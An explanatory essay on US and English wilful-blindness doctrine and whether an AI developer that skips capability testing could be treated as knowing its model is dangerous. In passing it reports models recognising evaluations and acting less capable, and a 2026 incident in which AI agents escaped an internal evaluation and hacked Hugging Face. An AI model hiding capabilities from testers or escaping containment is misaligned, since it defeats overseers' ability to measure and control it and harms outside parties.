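# When an AI developer's decision not to test amounts to deliberate ignorance

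## What wilful blindness means and how it could apply to untested AI models

Wilful blindness, also called deliberate ignorance, is a legal doctrine that lets a court treat a person as knowing a fact that they strongly suspected and deliberately avoided confirming. Many offences and some civil claims require proof that the defendant knew a particular fact, such as that a suitcase contained drugs. Without the doctrine, a courier who took care never to open the suitcase would have a good defence.

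An AI developer can end up in a similar position. The usual way to find out whether a new model can help someone break into a company's network or make a biological weapon is to test it. If the developer releases the model untested and a criminal uses it to do harm, a court may have to decide what the developer knew. Any offence would usually lie in releasing or selling the model, not in failing to test it, but the missing test can be evidence of the developer's state of mind at the time of release or sale.

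### What a capability evaluation can show

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, here whether it can help cause serious harm. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design "proxy tasks" that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to perform them. For cyberattacks, the proxy is often a "range", a simulated company network that the model tries to break into. If the model succeeds at the proxy tasks, the developer is meant to act on the result, for example by delaying release until it has dealt with the risk.

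The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a cyber range with no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title solved the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the result shows what they can do, which may be more than an ordinary customer could get from them.

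A model's abilities, including hacking, emerge during training rather than being programmed in, so, as Barnett and Thiergart put it, developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, "and sometimes not even then". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyberattack skill increasingly arrives as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. A developer that only meant to improve a model's coding may therefore have also made it better at hacking.

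The previous model's results are only a rough guide to what a new model can do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models' offensive cyber skills, reports average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra on one set of attack scenarios. In another suite, the rate on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. Someone with only the older model's scores would have had good reason to expect an improvement, but no good way to tell how large it would be or at what level of difficulty it would stop. Forecasts based on the general trend have also underestimated progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding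 past earlier projections* reports that newer models have again exceeded the projections.

Tests also have limits. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, evaluators readily show that a model can do something but rarely show with statistical rigour that it cannot. Much depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, and a weak effort can miss a capability the model has. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour to appear less dangerous, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

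Companies and governments nevertheless base major release decisions partly on these evaluations. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that skips a test therefore gives up the best evidence available, even though that evidence would not have provided certainty. Its position is roughly that of the courier who declines to look in the suitcase but might have missed a false bottom if he had looked.

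### The ladder of mental states

Criminal law grades defendants partly by their state of mind. The best-known American scheme is the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures first published in 1962, which has four levels of blame.

| Mental state | Meaning in the Code | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to do the act or cause the result | A developer releases a model because it wants criminals to break into a rival's network |
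| Knowledge | The person is aware that a fact exists, or that a result is practically certain | A developer's tests show that the model can break into defended networks, and it releases the model knowing this |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A developer sees a real chance that the model can do this and releases it without safeguards, hoping for the best |
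| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | A developer never considers cyberattacks, though any careful developer would have |

Proof of a higher mental state also satisfies any lower one, so a developer that acted knowingly was also legally reckless. If an offence names no mental state, the Code's default is that recklessness is enough. The difficult distinction is between knowledge and recklessness, because a developer that has not tested its model can nearly always say that it was aware only of a risk. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, some defendants who would otherwise be considered only reckless are treated as having knowledge.

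### Where the doctrine comes from

In a 2011 opinion reprinted by FindLaw, the US Supreme Court traced the idea of wilful blindness to England around 1860. In an early American example from 1882, a federal trial judge in New Jersey told a jury that a person may not shut his eyes to every source of information and then plead that he saw nothing.

The U.S. Supreme Court touched on wilful blindness in 1899, in *Spurr v. United States*. Spurr, the president of a Nashville bank, had certified four cheques, together worth $95,641.95, for a firm of cotton traders with an overdrawn account. He said that he had asked the cashier or the exchange clerk each time and had believed the answer. Chief Justice Fuller wrote in passing that a court may presume evil design if a bank officer "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the money is there, or is grossly indifferent to his duty to find out.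 The Court sided with Spurr because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury what a "wilful" violation was. Fuller had grouped deliberate ignorance with gross indifference, but the Court later distinguished them.

The doctrine's best-known modern form comes from *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A stranger in a Tijuana bar asked Jewell and a friend if they wanted to buy marijuana and offered them $100 to drive a car north across the border. Jewell drove it alone, with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. He testified that he did not know the drugs were there, but there was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had avoided finding out what was in it. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict if Jewell's ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result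 of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth.

The appeal judges upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. They reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are less than certain about. They also worried that if only positive knowledge counted, many drug couriers could truthfully swear that they had none, and a jury that believed them would have to acquit them.

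The judges took their definition of knowledge from section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if he "is aware of a high probability of its existence", unless he actually believes that the fact does not exist. Some states, including Delaware, have made this law. The Delaware Code's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) repeats the definition almost word for word. The definition does not require the person to have avoided learning the fact, so read literally it would cover a developer that thought its model very probably dangerous and had simply not got round to checking. It also applies only to existing facts. What a model can do is a fact on the day of release, but the harm that somebody later does with it is a result, and the Code requires awareness that a result is practically certain.

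Anthony Kennedy, then a Ninth Circuit judge, objected in his *Jewell* dissent that the jury instruction mentioned the purpose of avoiding the truth but did not require the defendant to be aware of a high probability that the fact in question was true. He gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may firmly intend to take it home without looking inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. By the same reasoning, a company that never tests a small translation model for hacking ability is not wilfully blind, because it had no reason to suspect that the model could hack.

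### The copied fryer

The Supreme Court took up the doctrine properly in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil case about a deep fryer. SEB, a French company, had patented a home fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where SEB's fryers carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it was free to sell the product, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

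SEB sued Sunbeam, settled, and then sued Pentalpha for inducing infringement, which means leading another company to infringe the patent. Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent until it heard about the Sunbeam lawsuit in April 1998. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, decided that Pentalpha's "deliberate indifference" to a known risk that SEB had a patent was enough to make it liable.

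The Supreme Court rejected that standard by eight votes to one but still ruled against Pentalpha. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, held that inducing infringement requires knowledge that the acts infringe a patent, and that wilful blindness can count as that knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists (the suspicion element) and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it (the avoidance element). The Federal Circuit's test required neither, because a "known risk" can be much smaller than a high probability, and a person can be indifferent without doing anything to avoid learning the fact. Alito wanted a standard clearly above recklessness and negligence that covers only people who "can almost be said to have actually known".

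The evidence against Pentalpha met even this standard. The company had researched the market and thought SEB's design valuable enough to copy. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings. Alito found it most telling that Pentalpha asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied the design, which would have made the check useful. He could see no motive for this except to create plausible deniability. A developer that simply doesn't run a test has done less than that, and at first sight looks closer to the indifference that the Court found insufficient.

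The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes the case as the first in which the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can satisfy a statutory requirement of knowledge, and says the ruling could apply to every federal crime with such a requirement. Lower courts had accepted the principle long before. Alito cited decisions from eleven federal appeals courts and marked only the court for the District of Columbia as contrary.

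Kennedy, now on the Supreme Court, dissented again and was the only justice to do so. He wrote that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. In his view, a person who believes that infringement is highly probable can still conclude that there is none, and that person cannot be said to know of any infringement. He also doubted that wilful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, and questioned whether a lawyer who avoids finding out that his client is lying is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie. He thought the doctrine unnecessary because a jury may infer actual knowledge from the same suspicious conduct. Finally, he objected that the Court had apparently settled the matter for criminal cases without hearing from criminal defence lawyers.

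The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now reflects part of Kennedy's objection. It combines the suspicion and avoidance elements with two exclusions: a jury may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed the fact was untrue, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". The instruction's commentary adds that prosecutors need not prove that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence, though whether motive should matter remains in dispute. Courts have also applied the doctrine well beyond drug couriers. One case in the commentary concerned a defendant who knew that a condominium's ceilings very probably contained asbestos and deliberately avoided learning the truth. That case is a closer parallel to an untested AI model than the one about a car full of marijuana.

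### When knowledge decides the case

Wilful blindness matters for an untested model only where the law requires knowledge of a fact that a test would have uncovered. A capability evaluation shows what a model can do, but not who will use it or for what.

To convict a developer of complicity in a customer's cyberattack, a prosecutor generally has to show that the developer knew of the crime and meant to help it. A developer may be quite sure that its model can write attack code without knowing that this particular customer is a criminal. Proof that the developer was wilfully blind to the model's abilities would therefore be only part of the case, and the prosecutor would still have to prove that it knew of the customer's plans.

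US law on material support for terrorism has a similar division. One federal offence covers knowingly supporting a designated foreign terrorist organisation, where the main question is what the developer knew about the recipient. Another covers providing support while knowing or intending that it will be used for listed terrorist crimes, and the model's capabilities are more directly relevant to that offence.

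Some export controls depend on knowledge that is closer to what a test would reveal. They restrict exports when the exporter knows that the goods or software will go towards a forbidden use, such as a weapons programme. The US Export Administration Regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and allow officials to infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of facts. If a case involved the question of whether a model was useful for such a purpose, skipping an evaluation could count as wilful avoidance.

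Wilful blindness may apply most directly to false claims made to the government. Suppose a developer sells a model to a federal agency and certifies, without having tested it, that its hacking ability is below a certain level. An evaluation would measure exactly the fact in dispute. But the False Claims Act, the main federal statute on such claims, defines "knowingly" to include reckless disregard as well as deliberate ignorance. The government could win by proving recklessness, so a court might never need to decide whether the developer was wilfully blind.

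In many cases, liability does not depend on whether the developer was wilfully blind. Someone who sues a developer for negligence must show a lack of reasonable care, and releasing a model untested may be strong evidence of that, whatever the developer suspected. Strict liability requires no fault. Crimes of recklessness require only that the developer consciously took an unjustifiable risk. Wilful blindness could still affect how severely a court views the conduct in these cases.

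No court appears to have applied wilful blindness to an untested AI model as of early December 2026. One incident that might have produced a ruling occurred in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that no criminal offence squarely fits what happened, because the law requires a human actor with a guilty mind and the agents acted on their own. Wilful blindness would not have closed this gap, because it can stand in for a defendant's knowledge but not for a missing offence. Hugging Face did not sue, and worked with OpenAI to repair the damage.

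Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on the UK's law on failure to prevent fraud. A company whose AI system caused serious harm would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. A missing test would count against the company, and nobody would have to prove what its managers knew. Until a legislature passes such a law, lawyers will have to use cases like the fryer and the car to argue whether a decision not to test amounts to wilful blindness in offences that require knowledge.

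### An invented developer

Larkfield, an invented company, sells general-purpose AI models. Its published safety policy sets a danger threshold for cyberattacks, which a model crosses if it can break into a defended company network without human help. Larkfield's last model nearly reached this threshold in testing, getting through most of a simulated network before it stalled. Larkfield trained its next model with more computing power, and the new model writes noticeably better code. The company is about to release it with the same safeguards as the last one and without any cyber evaluation.

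Larkfield's decision not to test has three possible explanations. The company may lack the staff and time, because its evaluation team is small, a proper test would take weeks, and a competitor is about to launch. Its leaders may refuse on principle, because they think that coaxing a model into attacking networks is itself dangerous or that a clean result would give false comfort. Or a company lawyer may have warned that a bad result would be legal notice, meaning information that an opponent could later use to show that Larkfield knew of the danger, and the managers may have cancelled the test to avoid creating that record. These explanations can overlap in a real company, and the manager who approves the release may not share the reasons of the manager who cancelled the test.

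## How strongly a developer must already suspect the danger

Larkfield's managers know that the last model came close to the danger threshold and that the new one writes better code. Before a court could treat them as knowing that the new model can break into a defended network, it would have to find that they strongly suspected it could. This suspicion element depends on what the managers actually believed and which fact that belief concerned.

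### What counts as a strong suspicion

The belief has to be the defendant's own, so it is not enough that a sensible person in the manager's position would have been alarmed. *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022), which draws on hundreds of recent cases, cites a federal appeals court's ruling that jurors should not be told a defendant "should have known better". The same court had earlier accepted warning signs that would alert a prudent person as evidence of what the defendant suspected. The two positions are compatible because jurors usually have to infer what a manager suspected from what she saw. But if Larkfield's release manager never read the old model's results and honestly thought of the new one as a coding assistant, she did not suspect the danger, however careless she was.

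A manager need not have been thinking about the danger when she approved the release. Simons describes a driver who puts a loaded gun in his briefcase, sets off for work and is not thinking about the gun when the police stop him. He still seems to be carrying it knowingly, though he presumably would not be if he had packed it a year earlier and forgotten about it. A manager who read the old model's results in the spring and approved the new model in the autumn is like the driver who has just packed the gun, unless she had really forgotten the results.

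The fact must also have seemed highly probable to her. Simons found that courts almost never define "high probability", but he is nearly certain that the drafters of the *Model Penal Code* meant more than 50%. Recklessness requires only a "substantial" risk, so a high probability must be greater than that. The drafters' commentary also describes the Code's rule as narrower than an Ohio law that required only that a fact be "probable". If "probable" means more likely than not, the Code's standard must be higher than 50%, perhaps considerably.

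The few courts that have tried to explain the phrase have used very different words. In 1986 the Seventh Circuit required "a fairly large amount of knowledge" before a failure to investigate could count as deliberate ignorance. In 2010 the Eighth Circuit required facts that put the defendant on notice that crime was "probably afoot". In 2014 the Eleventh Circuit used a test that was met if the defendant purposely contrived to avoid the facts, and it did not mention suspicion. Read literally, that test would cover the child with the gift-wrapped package in Kennedy's *Jewell* dissent. In other circuits, a developer that put the probability of danger at 10% or 20% would probably be reckless at most.

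Not every court accepts the defence that the defendant sincerely believed the fact to be untrue, and Simons doubts that it makes sense. In his example, Ben thinks there is a 70% chance that his package contains drugs, so he can hardly also believe that it contains none. Jen and Ken each put the chance at 40%, but Jen has concluded that there are no drugs and Ken has reached no conclusion. If 40% were enough for suspicion, Ken could be convicted and Jen could not, although their estimates were the same. If the law requires suspicion above 50%, the defence adds almost nothing, because a manager who sincerely believes that the model is below the threshold does not think it highly probable that the model crosses it.

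The sincere belief must also concern the fact that the offence requires the developer to know. Larkfield's managers may be confident that their safeguards will stop customers from using the model to attack anyone, and still be sure that the model can break into networks with its safeguards off. If an offence requires knowledge of that capability, their confidence in the safeguards does not help them. It is also not enough to hope for the best or to point out that nobody has yet shown that the model is dangerous.

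### Which fact the developer must suspect

A developer might suspect that AI is dangerous in general, that its new model has a particular capability, or that a particular customer is planning a crime. The suspicion has to be about whatever fact the offence requires the defendant to know. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction leaves a blank for that fact and gives the example that drugs were in the defendant's car. A defendant's belief that he was involved in something shady would not satisfy the instruction. Simons complains that when an offence has several elements, it is often unclear which facts the defendant has to know.

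The leading English case on how closely a suspicion must match the fact is about a ship, the *Star Sea*. In May 1990 an engineer's torch started a fire on board. After about two and a half hours the master tried to smother it with carbon dioxide, but it kept burning and spread to the accommodation. The owners claimed for a total loss. Under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, insurers need not pay for a loss caused by a ship's unseaworthiness if the owner was privy to the unseaworthiness, meaning that he knew of it or turned a blind eye to it.

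According to Casemine's *Manifest Shipping Company Limited v. Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Limited and Others*, the *Star Sea* was unseaworthy because its master did not know how to use the carbon dioxide system properly and its funnel dampers were defective. The insurers argued that the managers' poor response to earlier fires on two other ships in the fleet, the *Centaurus* and the *Kastora*, showed that the managers had turned a blind eye to the same weaknesses on the *Star Sea*.

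In *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd* (2001), the House of Lords held that "blind-eye knowledge" requires a firm suspicion about the specific defect. Lord Scott described it as a suspicion that certain facts may exist, combined with a decision not to take any step to confirm them. He recalled Nelson at the battle of Copenhagen, who put the telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing what he knew he would see. Nelson is an extreme example, because on this telling he already knew. Lord Clyde could find no evidence that the shipowners had suspected the master of any incompetence, let alone "in the particular respect which mattered", or that they had suspected the dampers were defective. The managers might have been grossly negligent, but that did not amount to knowledge.

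Lord Scott's phrase "may exist" sounds weaker than the American "high probability", but the requirement of firm grounds partly narrows the gap. Rosling King's *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2019) reports that the Court of Appeal restated this requirement in *Group Seven*, a case about dishonesty. The suspicion must be firmly grounded and more than speculation, but weaker suspicions are "not wholly irrelevant" to whether someone who assisted a wrong acted dishonestly. In an English case about dishonest assistance, a vague worry at Larkfield could therefore count against the developer even if it fell short of blind-eye knowledge.

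Larkfield's last model is a weak parallel to the *Centaurus* and the *Kastora*, though its lawyers would like to compare them because the last model, like those ships, is not the one at issue. The earlier fires did not show that this ship's master was badly trained or that its dampers had failed. The old model's test measured the same ability now in question, and Larkfield built the new model to be more capable. A closer maritime parallel would be a damper that nearly failed last year's inspection and has since had another year to rust.

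The suspected fact is best defined as it is in Larkfield's own policy, as whether the model can break into a defended company network without human help. Larkfield's managers almost certainly believe that the new model is better at hacking than the old one, but that fact is too broad, because a model can improve and still fall short of the threshold. A particular later crime, such as someone using the model to exploit a flaw in one hospital's login page, is too narrow, because nobody at Larkfield will have suspected it and no capability evaluation would have predicted it.

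Some offences, such as complicity in a customer's crime, also require knowledge about the customer. The US Supreme Court considered a civil version of this problem in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 an ISIS attacker killed Nawras Alassaf at a nightclub in Istanbul. His family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that makes a person liable for aiding and abetting an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies had allowed ISIS to use their platforms, and the justices unanimously rejected the claim (Howe 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*).

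Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) quotes Justice Thomas's definition of aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the family had to show that the companies had culpably associated themselves with the Istanbul attack, not just helped ISIS as an organisation, and had failed to do so. A company can know a good deal about misuse of its services in general without having taken part in any particular crime, so the claim did not fail because the companies lacked information about how terrorists used their services.

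Paul, Weiss (2023), a law firm, notes two qualifications that could matter to an AI developer. A defendant can be liable without having known of the specific attack, and courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Like Twitter, Larkfield sells to everyone on the same terms. But a model that plans and carries out a break-in helps a criminal much more than a website that hosts his videos, so a court might accept weaker proof of what Larkfield knew about him. The proof would still have to show knowledge about the customer, not only about the model.

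A pending AI case has the same gap. In a 2026 complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General alleges that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted" and that the company pressed ahead "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". A company can know that a chatbot is dangerous without knowing that a particular user is planning a shooting. The state is relying on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, so it may not have to prove that OpenAI knew of any particular user's plans.

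### Which warning signs carry most weight

Where the offence depends on the model's capability, the prosecutor has to show that the developer suspected that capability. The best evidence is a written forecast by the company that its next model will cross the threshold, because it states a belief that a jury would have to infer from most other warning signs. Suppose that Larkfield's managers, to justify the cost of training, predicted in a planning document that the new model would get through the whole simulated network in which the old one stalled. A prosecutor would need little else to prove suspicion. Forecasts about AI in general are far weaker evidence. In a 2025 paper, Google DeepMind wrote that AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks could plausibly arrive by 2030 and do severe harm. The paper is almost no evidence of what Google believed any one of its models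 could do.

The next kind of evidence is an outside tester's report on the new model, if it reached the people who decided on the release. A developer that had received AISI's 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra would have something close to actual knowledge of the danger, so a prosecutor would hardly need the doctrine of wilful blindness.

Below that is a near-threshold result from the previous model, which is Larkfield's situation. The strength of the suspicion depends heavily on how near the result was. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed AISI's test completely, and nobody who had seen only that result could have called GPT-6 Astra's success highly probable. A developer whose previous model got most of the way through would have more reason to expect the next one to succeed. The developers in Bengio and colleagues' report added safeguards in 2025 on much weaker evidence, because their tests could not rule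 out help with biological weapons. A developer that ignored such a result might only be reckless.

Staff warnings are harder to rank because they vary so much. If an engineer reports that the new model found and exploited a flaw in a company server during routine coding work, she is describing the capability itself, and her warning may outweigh the old model's score. General unease, such as a colleague's complaint that the company is moving too fast, should rank near the bottom even when many people share it.

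Incidents vary just as widely in how strong they are as evidence. If an early version of Larkfield's new model had broken into a real network, that would be stronger evidence than anything else here. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed for four nonprofits in November 2026, lists several incidents from that year. The July attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence of what the OpenAI models behind it could do. An agent also gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. But the list also includes a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police, and sending one takes no hacking skill. All of these incidents involved other companies' models rather than Larkfield's.

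Rivals' test results are usually the weakest evidence. They have some value because competing developers' models often reach similar abilities at about the same time. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos in cyberattack tests. But Larkfield cannot easily tell how closely its own training resembles a rival's. A rival's strong result shows that the risk is real, which helps to prove recklessness, though by itself it would seldom make the danger seem highly probable.

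### Adding the warning signs together

Several moderate warnings can add up to a strong suspicion. Suppose Larkfield's head of safety starts with a 10% belief that the new model crosses the threshold, or odds of 1 to 9, before considering any specific evidence. She then considers the old model's near miss. If such a near miss is four times as likely when the new model is dangerous as when it is not, her odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

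A security firm with early access to the model now writes to say that it got through several layers of a client's test network. This is not a proper capability evaluation, but suppose that such a report is five times likelier if the model is dangerous. The whole calculation is:

1/9 × 4 × 5 = 20/9

Odds of 20 to 9 are a probability of 20/29, or about 69%. Either warning alone would have left her below 50%, at 31% with only the near miss and 36% with only the firm's report.

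The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If she started with a belief of 5%, she would finish at 51%; if she started at 20%, she would finish at 83%. The multiplication also assumes that the second warning adds something new. If the security firm had read the old model's results and was partly repeating them, its report might be only twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The odds of danger would then be 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. A trial could easily turn into an argument about how much Larkfield learned from the second warning.

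It is uncertain whether 69% is a high probability. It is if the threshold is 50%, but it might not be if the Code's drafters meant considerably more. The calculation also shows only what the head of safety should have believed on these assumptions, while the element concerns what she did believe. An email in which she worked out the 69% herself would be excellent evidence against her. But if an expert witness does the calculation for the first time at trial, the jury still has to decide whether she had reached the conclusion a reasonable person would have reached.

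This partly explains why courts set no number. Few couriers or managers think in percentages, so a fixed figure would often require proof of a belief that nobody held in that form. Two honest experts could also estimate the probability at 47% and 69% from the same evidence. Jurors in a criminal trial would have to distinguish how likely the defendant thought the fact was from how sure they are that she thought so, which must be beyond reasonable doubt. A published figure might even help the people the doctrine targets avoid liability, since a company that knew the threshold was 50% could make sure no internal estimate exceeded 49%.

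Judges have faced little pressure to be clearer. Simons found that appeal courts often identify mistakes in wilful blindness instructions but almost never overturn a conviction because of them. Because the instructions are vague, one jury may convict on a suspicion that another would think too weak. Simons wants courts to narrow the doctrine significantly or, better, to stop using it until research shows that juries can apply it accurately and consistently.

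### Executives' public warnings as proof of knowledge

The heads of several AI companies have said publicly that AI could be catastrophic, and a pending lawsuit relies on those statements. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, alleging that the companies "knowingly" created technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the most advanced ones they had on that date.

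Platkin LLP's complaint has a quotation for each company. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of the future of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has acknowledged concerns about cybersecurity, biological risks and keeping control of superhuman AI. For Google, the complaint relies on the 2025 DeepMind paper.

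The nonprofits may not have to prove wilful blindness. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. They argue that five of the companies' practices are unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers. They also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance. No defendant had responded by the following day, and no court had ruled. But if a prosecutor used the same quotations, most would fail to show that a developer suspected a particular model of being dangerous.

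Amodei's 25% is too low to be a high probability, and it concerns the future of AI as a whole, including what other companies and governments do with it. Altman's "probably most likely" sounds high enough, but he said it more than a decade before the models now in dispute existed, and a prosecutor has to prove what a developer believed when it released the model. Zuckerberg named the right kinds of danger but didn't say how likely they were or which model posed them. These executives were worried about AI in general, but nobody has shown that they suspected a particular model, which would be the equivalent of suspecting the dampers on a particular ship in the *Star Sea*.

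Anthropic made a more recent statement that same week, in the paperwork for its planned share sale. It told investors that an AI catastrophe could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Because the statement came from the company itself, there is no argument about whether an executive was speaking for it. But it describes how bad a catastrophe could be rather than how likely one is, and companies selling shares are expected to disclose even risks they think unlikely.

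The plaintiffs also allege that the companies do not fully understand their own systems. Hetzscholdt objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding as an inability to control the systems. Incomplete understanding also does not by itself establish suspicion, because a developer that admits it doesn't know what its model can do may still think the danger quite improbable. Releasing the model despite that uncertainty may well be reckless.

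The quotations would be more useful for other purposes. They help to prove that an executive consciously took a risk, because someone who has warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks for years can hardly say that the possibility never occurred to him. They would also make it harder for him to claim that he sincerely believed a powerful new model was harmless, if there were specific evidence that it was not. The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company, is evidence of that kind. After it, OpenAI could not plausibly say that it doubted whether the models running those agents could hack, whatever Altman had said in 2015.

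## When leaving a test undone counts as deliberate avoidance

Suppose a jury finds that Larkfield's head of safety thought it 69% likely that the new model crossed the threshold, and accepts this as a strong suspicion. That alone makes her reckless at most. The prosecutor must also prove deliberate avoidance, which is harder when the complaint is about a missing test, because Alito's opinion in *Global-Tech* requires "deliberate actions" to avoid learning the fact. Larkfield can answer that it took no action.

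That answer is weaker than it sounds. Pentalpha did act when it hired a patent lawyer, but that could only have helped it find the patent. It stayed ignorant by omission, because it did not tell him about the copied fryer. The Court evidently accepted that people can avoid a fact partly by leaving something undone. Lower courts differ about how much more a prosecutor must prove.

### The landlord and the investor

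In 1982 Nicholas Janis rented out a house near Chicago to a bookmaker he knew, who said he wanted it for a recently divorced friend. A gambling business used the house to take bets by telephone, and a jury convicted Janis of running the business or helping it. His guilt depended on whether he had known what the house was for. He drove to work every day on a main road near the house, and the government said he could easily have turned off to look.

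The Seventh Circuit's decision in *United States v. Giovanetti* (Posner, 1990) found that this was not avoidance. Janis had shown no curiosity, but he "did nothing to prevent the truth from being communicated to him". It would have been avoidance if the house had stood on the main road and Janis had changed his route for fear of what he might see. Janis got a new trial because the trial judge should not have mentioned deliberate ignorance to the jury.

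Posner reasoned the same way in *United States v. Macias* in 2015, after *Global-Tech*. Macias had moved money to Mexico for a drug cartel. He said he had assumed the money came from smuggling people, his own former trade, and he never asked. The sums were far larger than people-smugglers handle. But Posner stressed Alito's requirement of deliberate actions, found no evidence of any, and overturned the conviction, which carried a 25-year sentence. The result might have been different if a cartel member had offered to tell Macias what they smuggled and he had replied, "I don't want to know."

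Even Posner accepted in Janis's case that avoidance can be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". His example was a man who must have believed some scotch was stolen and resolutely refused to find out for sure. A Larkfield manager who drafts an email asking for a cyber test, decides against it and deletes the draft might fit that description, though a prosecutor would struggle to prove what she was thinking.

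Prosecutors would prefer to rely on the case of Frederic Bourke. In 1998 his investment company began investing in a plan by the businessman Viktor Kozeny to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company, eventually putting in about $8 million. Kozeny was bribing officials to approve the sale. Prosecutors argued mainly that Bourke knew this because Kozeny's lawyer had told him. If he didn't know, they argued, he had strongly suspected the bribery and avoided confirming it. The jury convicted him of conspiring to break the US law against bribing foreign officials.

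Writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, Pooler (2011) upheld Bourke's conviction in *USA v. Bourke*. She thought the strongest evidence of avoidance was a recorded call with a fellow investor and their lawyers, in which Bourke wondered what they would do if someone at dinner mentioned having paid a ten-million-dollar bribe. Bourke's own lawyer had told him that if he thought there might be bribes, he could not just look the other way. Prosecutors also called a lawyer who had examined the same investment for another client. He had gone to Switzerland, questioned Kozeny's lawyer and told his client it was "a dumb investment". Pooler held that prosecutors could properly argue that Bourke had not asked his own lawyers for similar checks because he was avoiding the answer.

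This is much closer to a missing test, because the prosecutors were complaining about an inquiry that Bourke never ordered. But he had also helped to form separate American companies to shield investors from liability, and he sat on their boards instead of the main company's. Pooler thought this had let him take part without learning what the main company was doing. Her decision therefore does not settle whether failing to ask counts as deliberate avoidance when the defendant has taken no such steps. She did quote an earlier ruling that it can, if the circumstances were "so overwhelmingly suspicious" that not asking shows a deliberate effort to stay ignorant.

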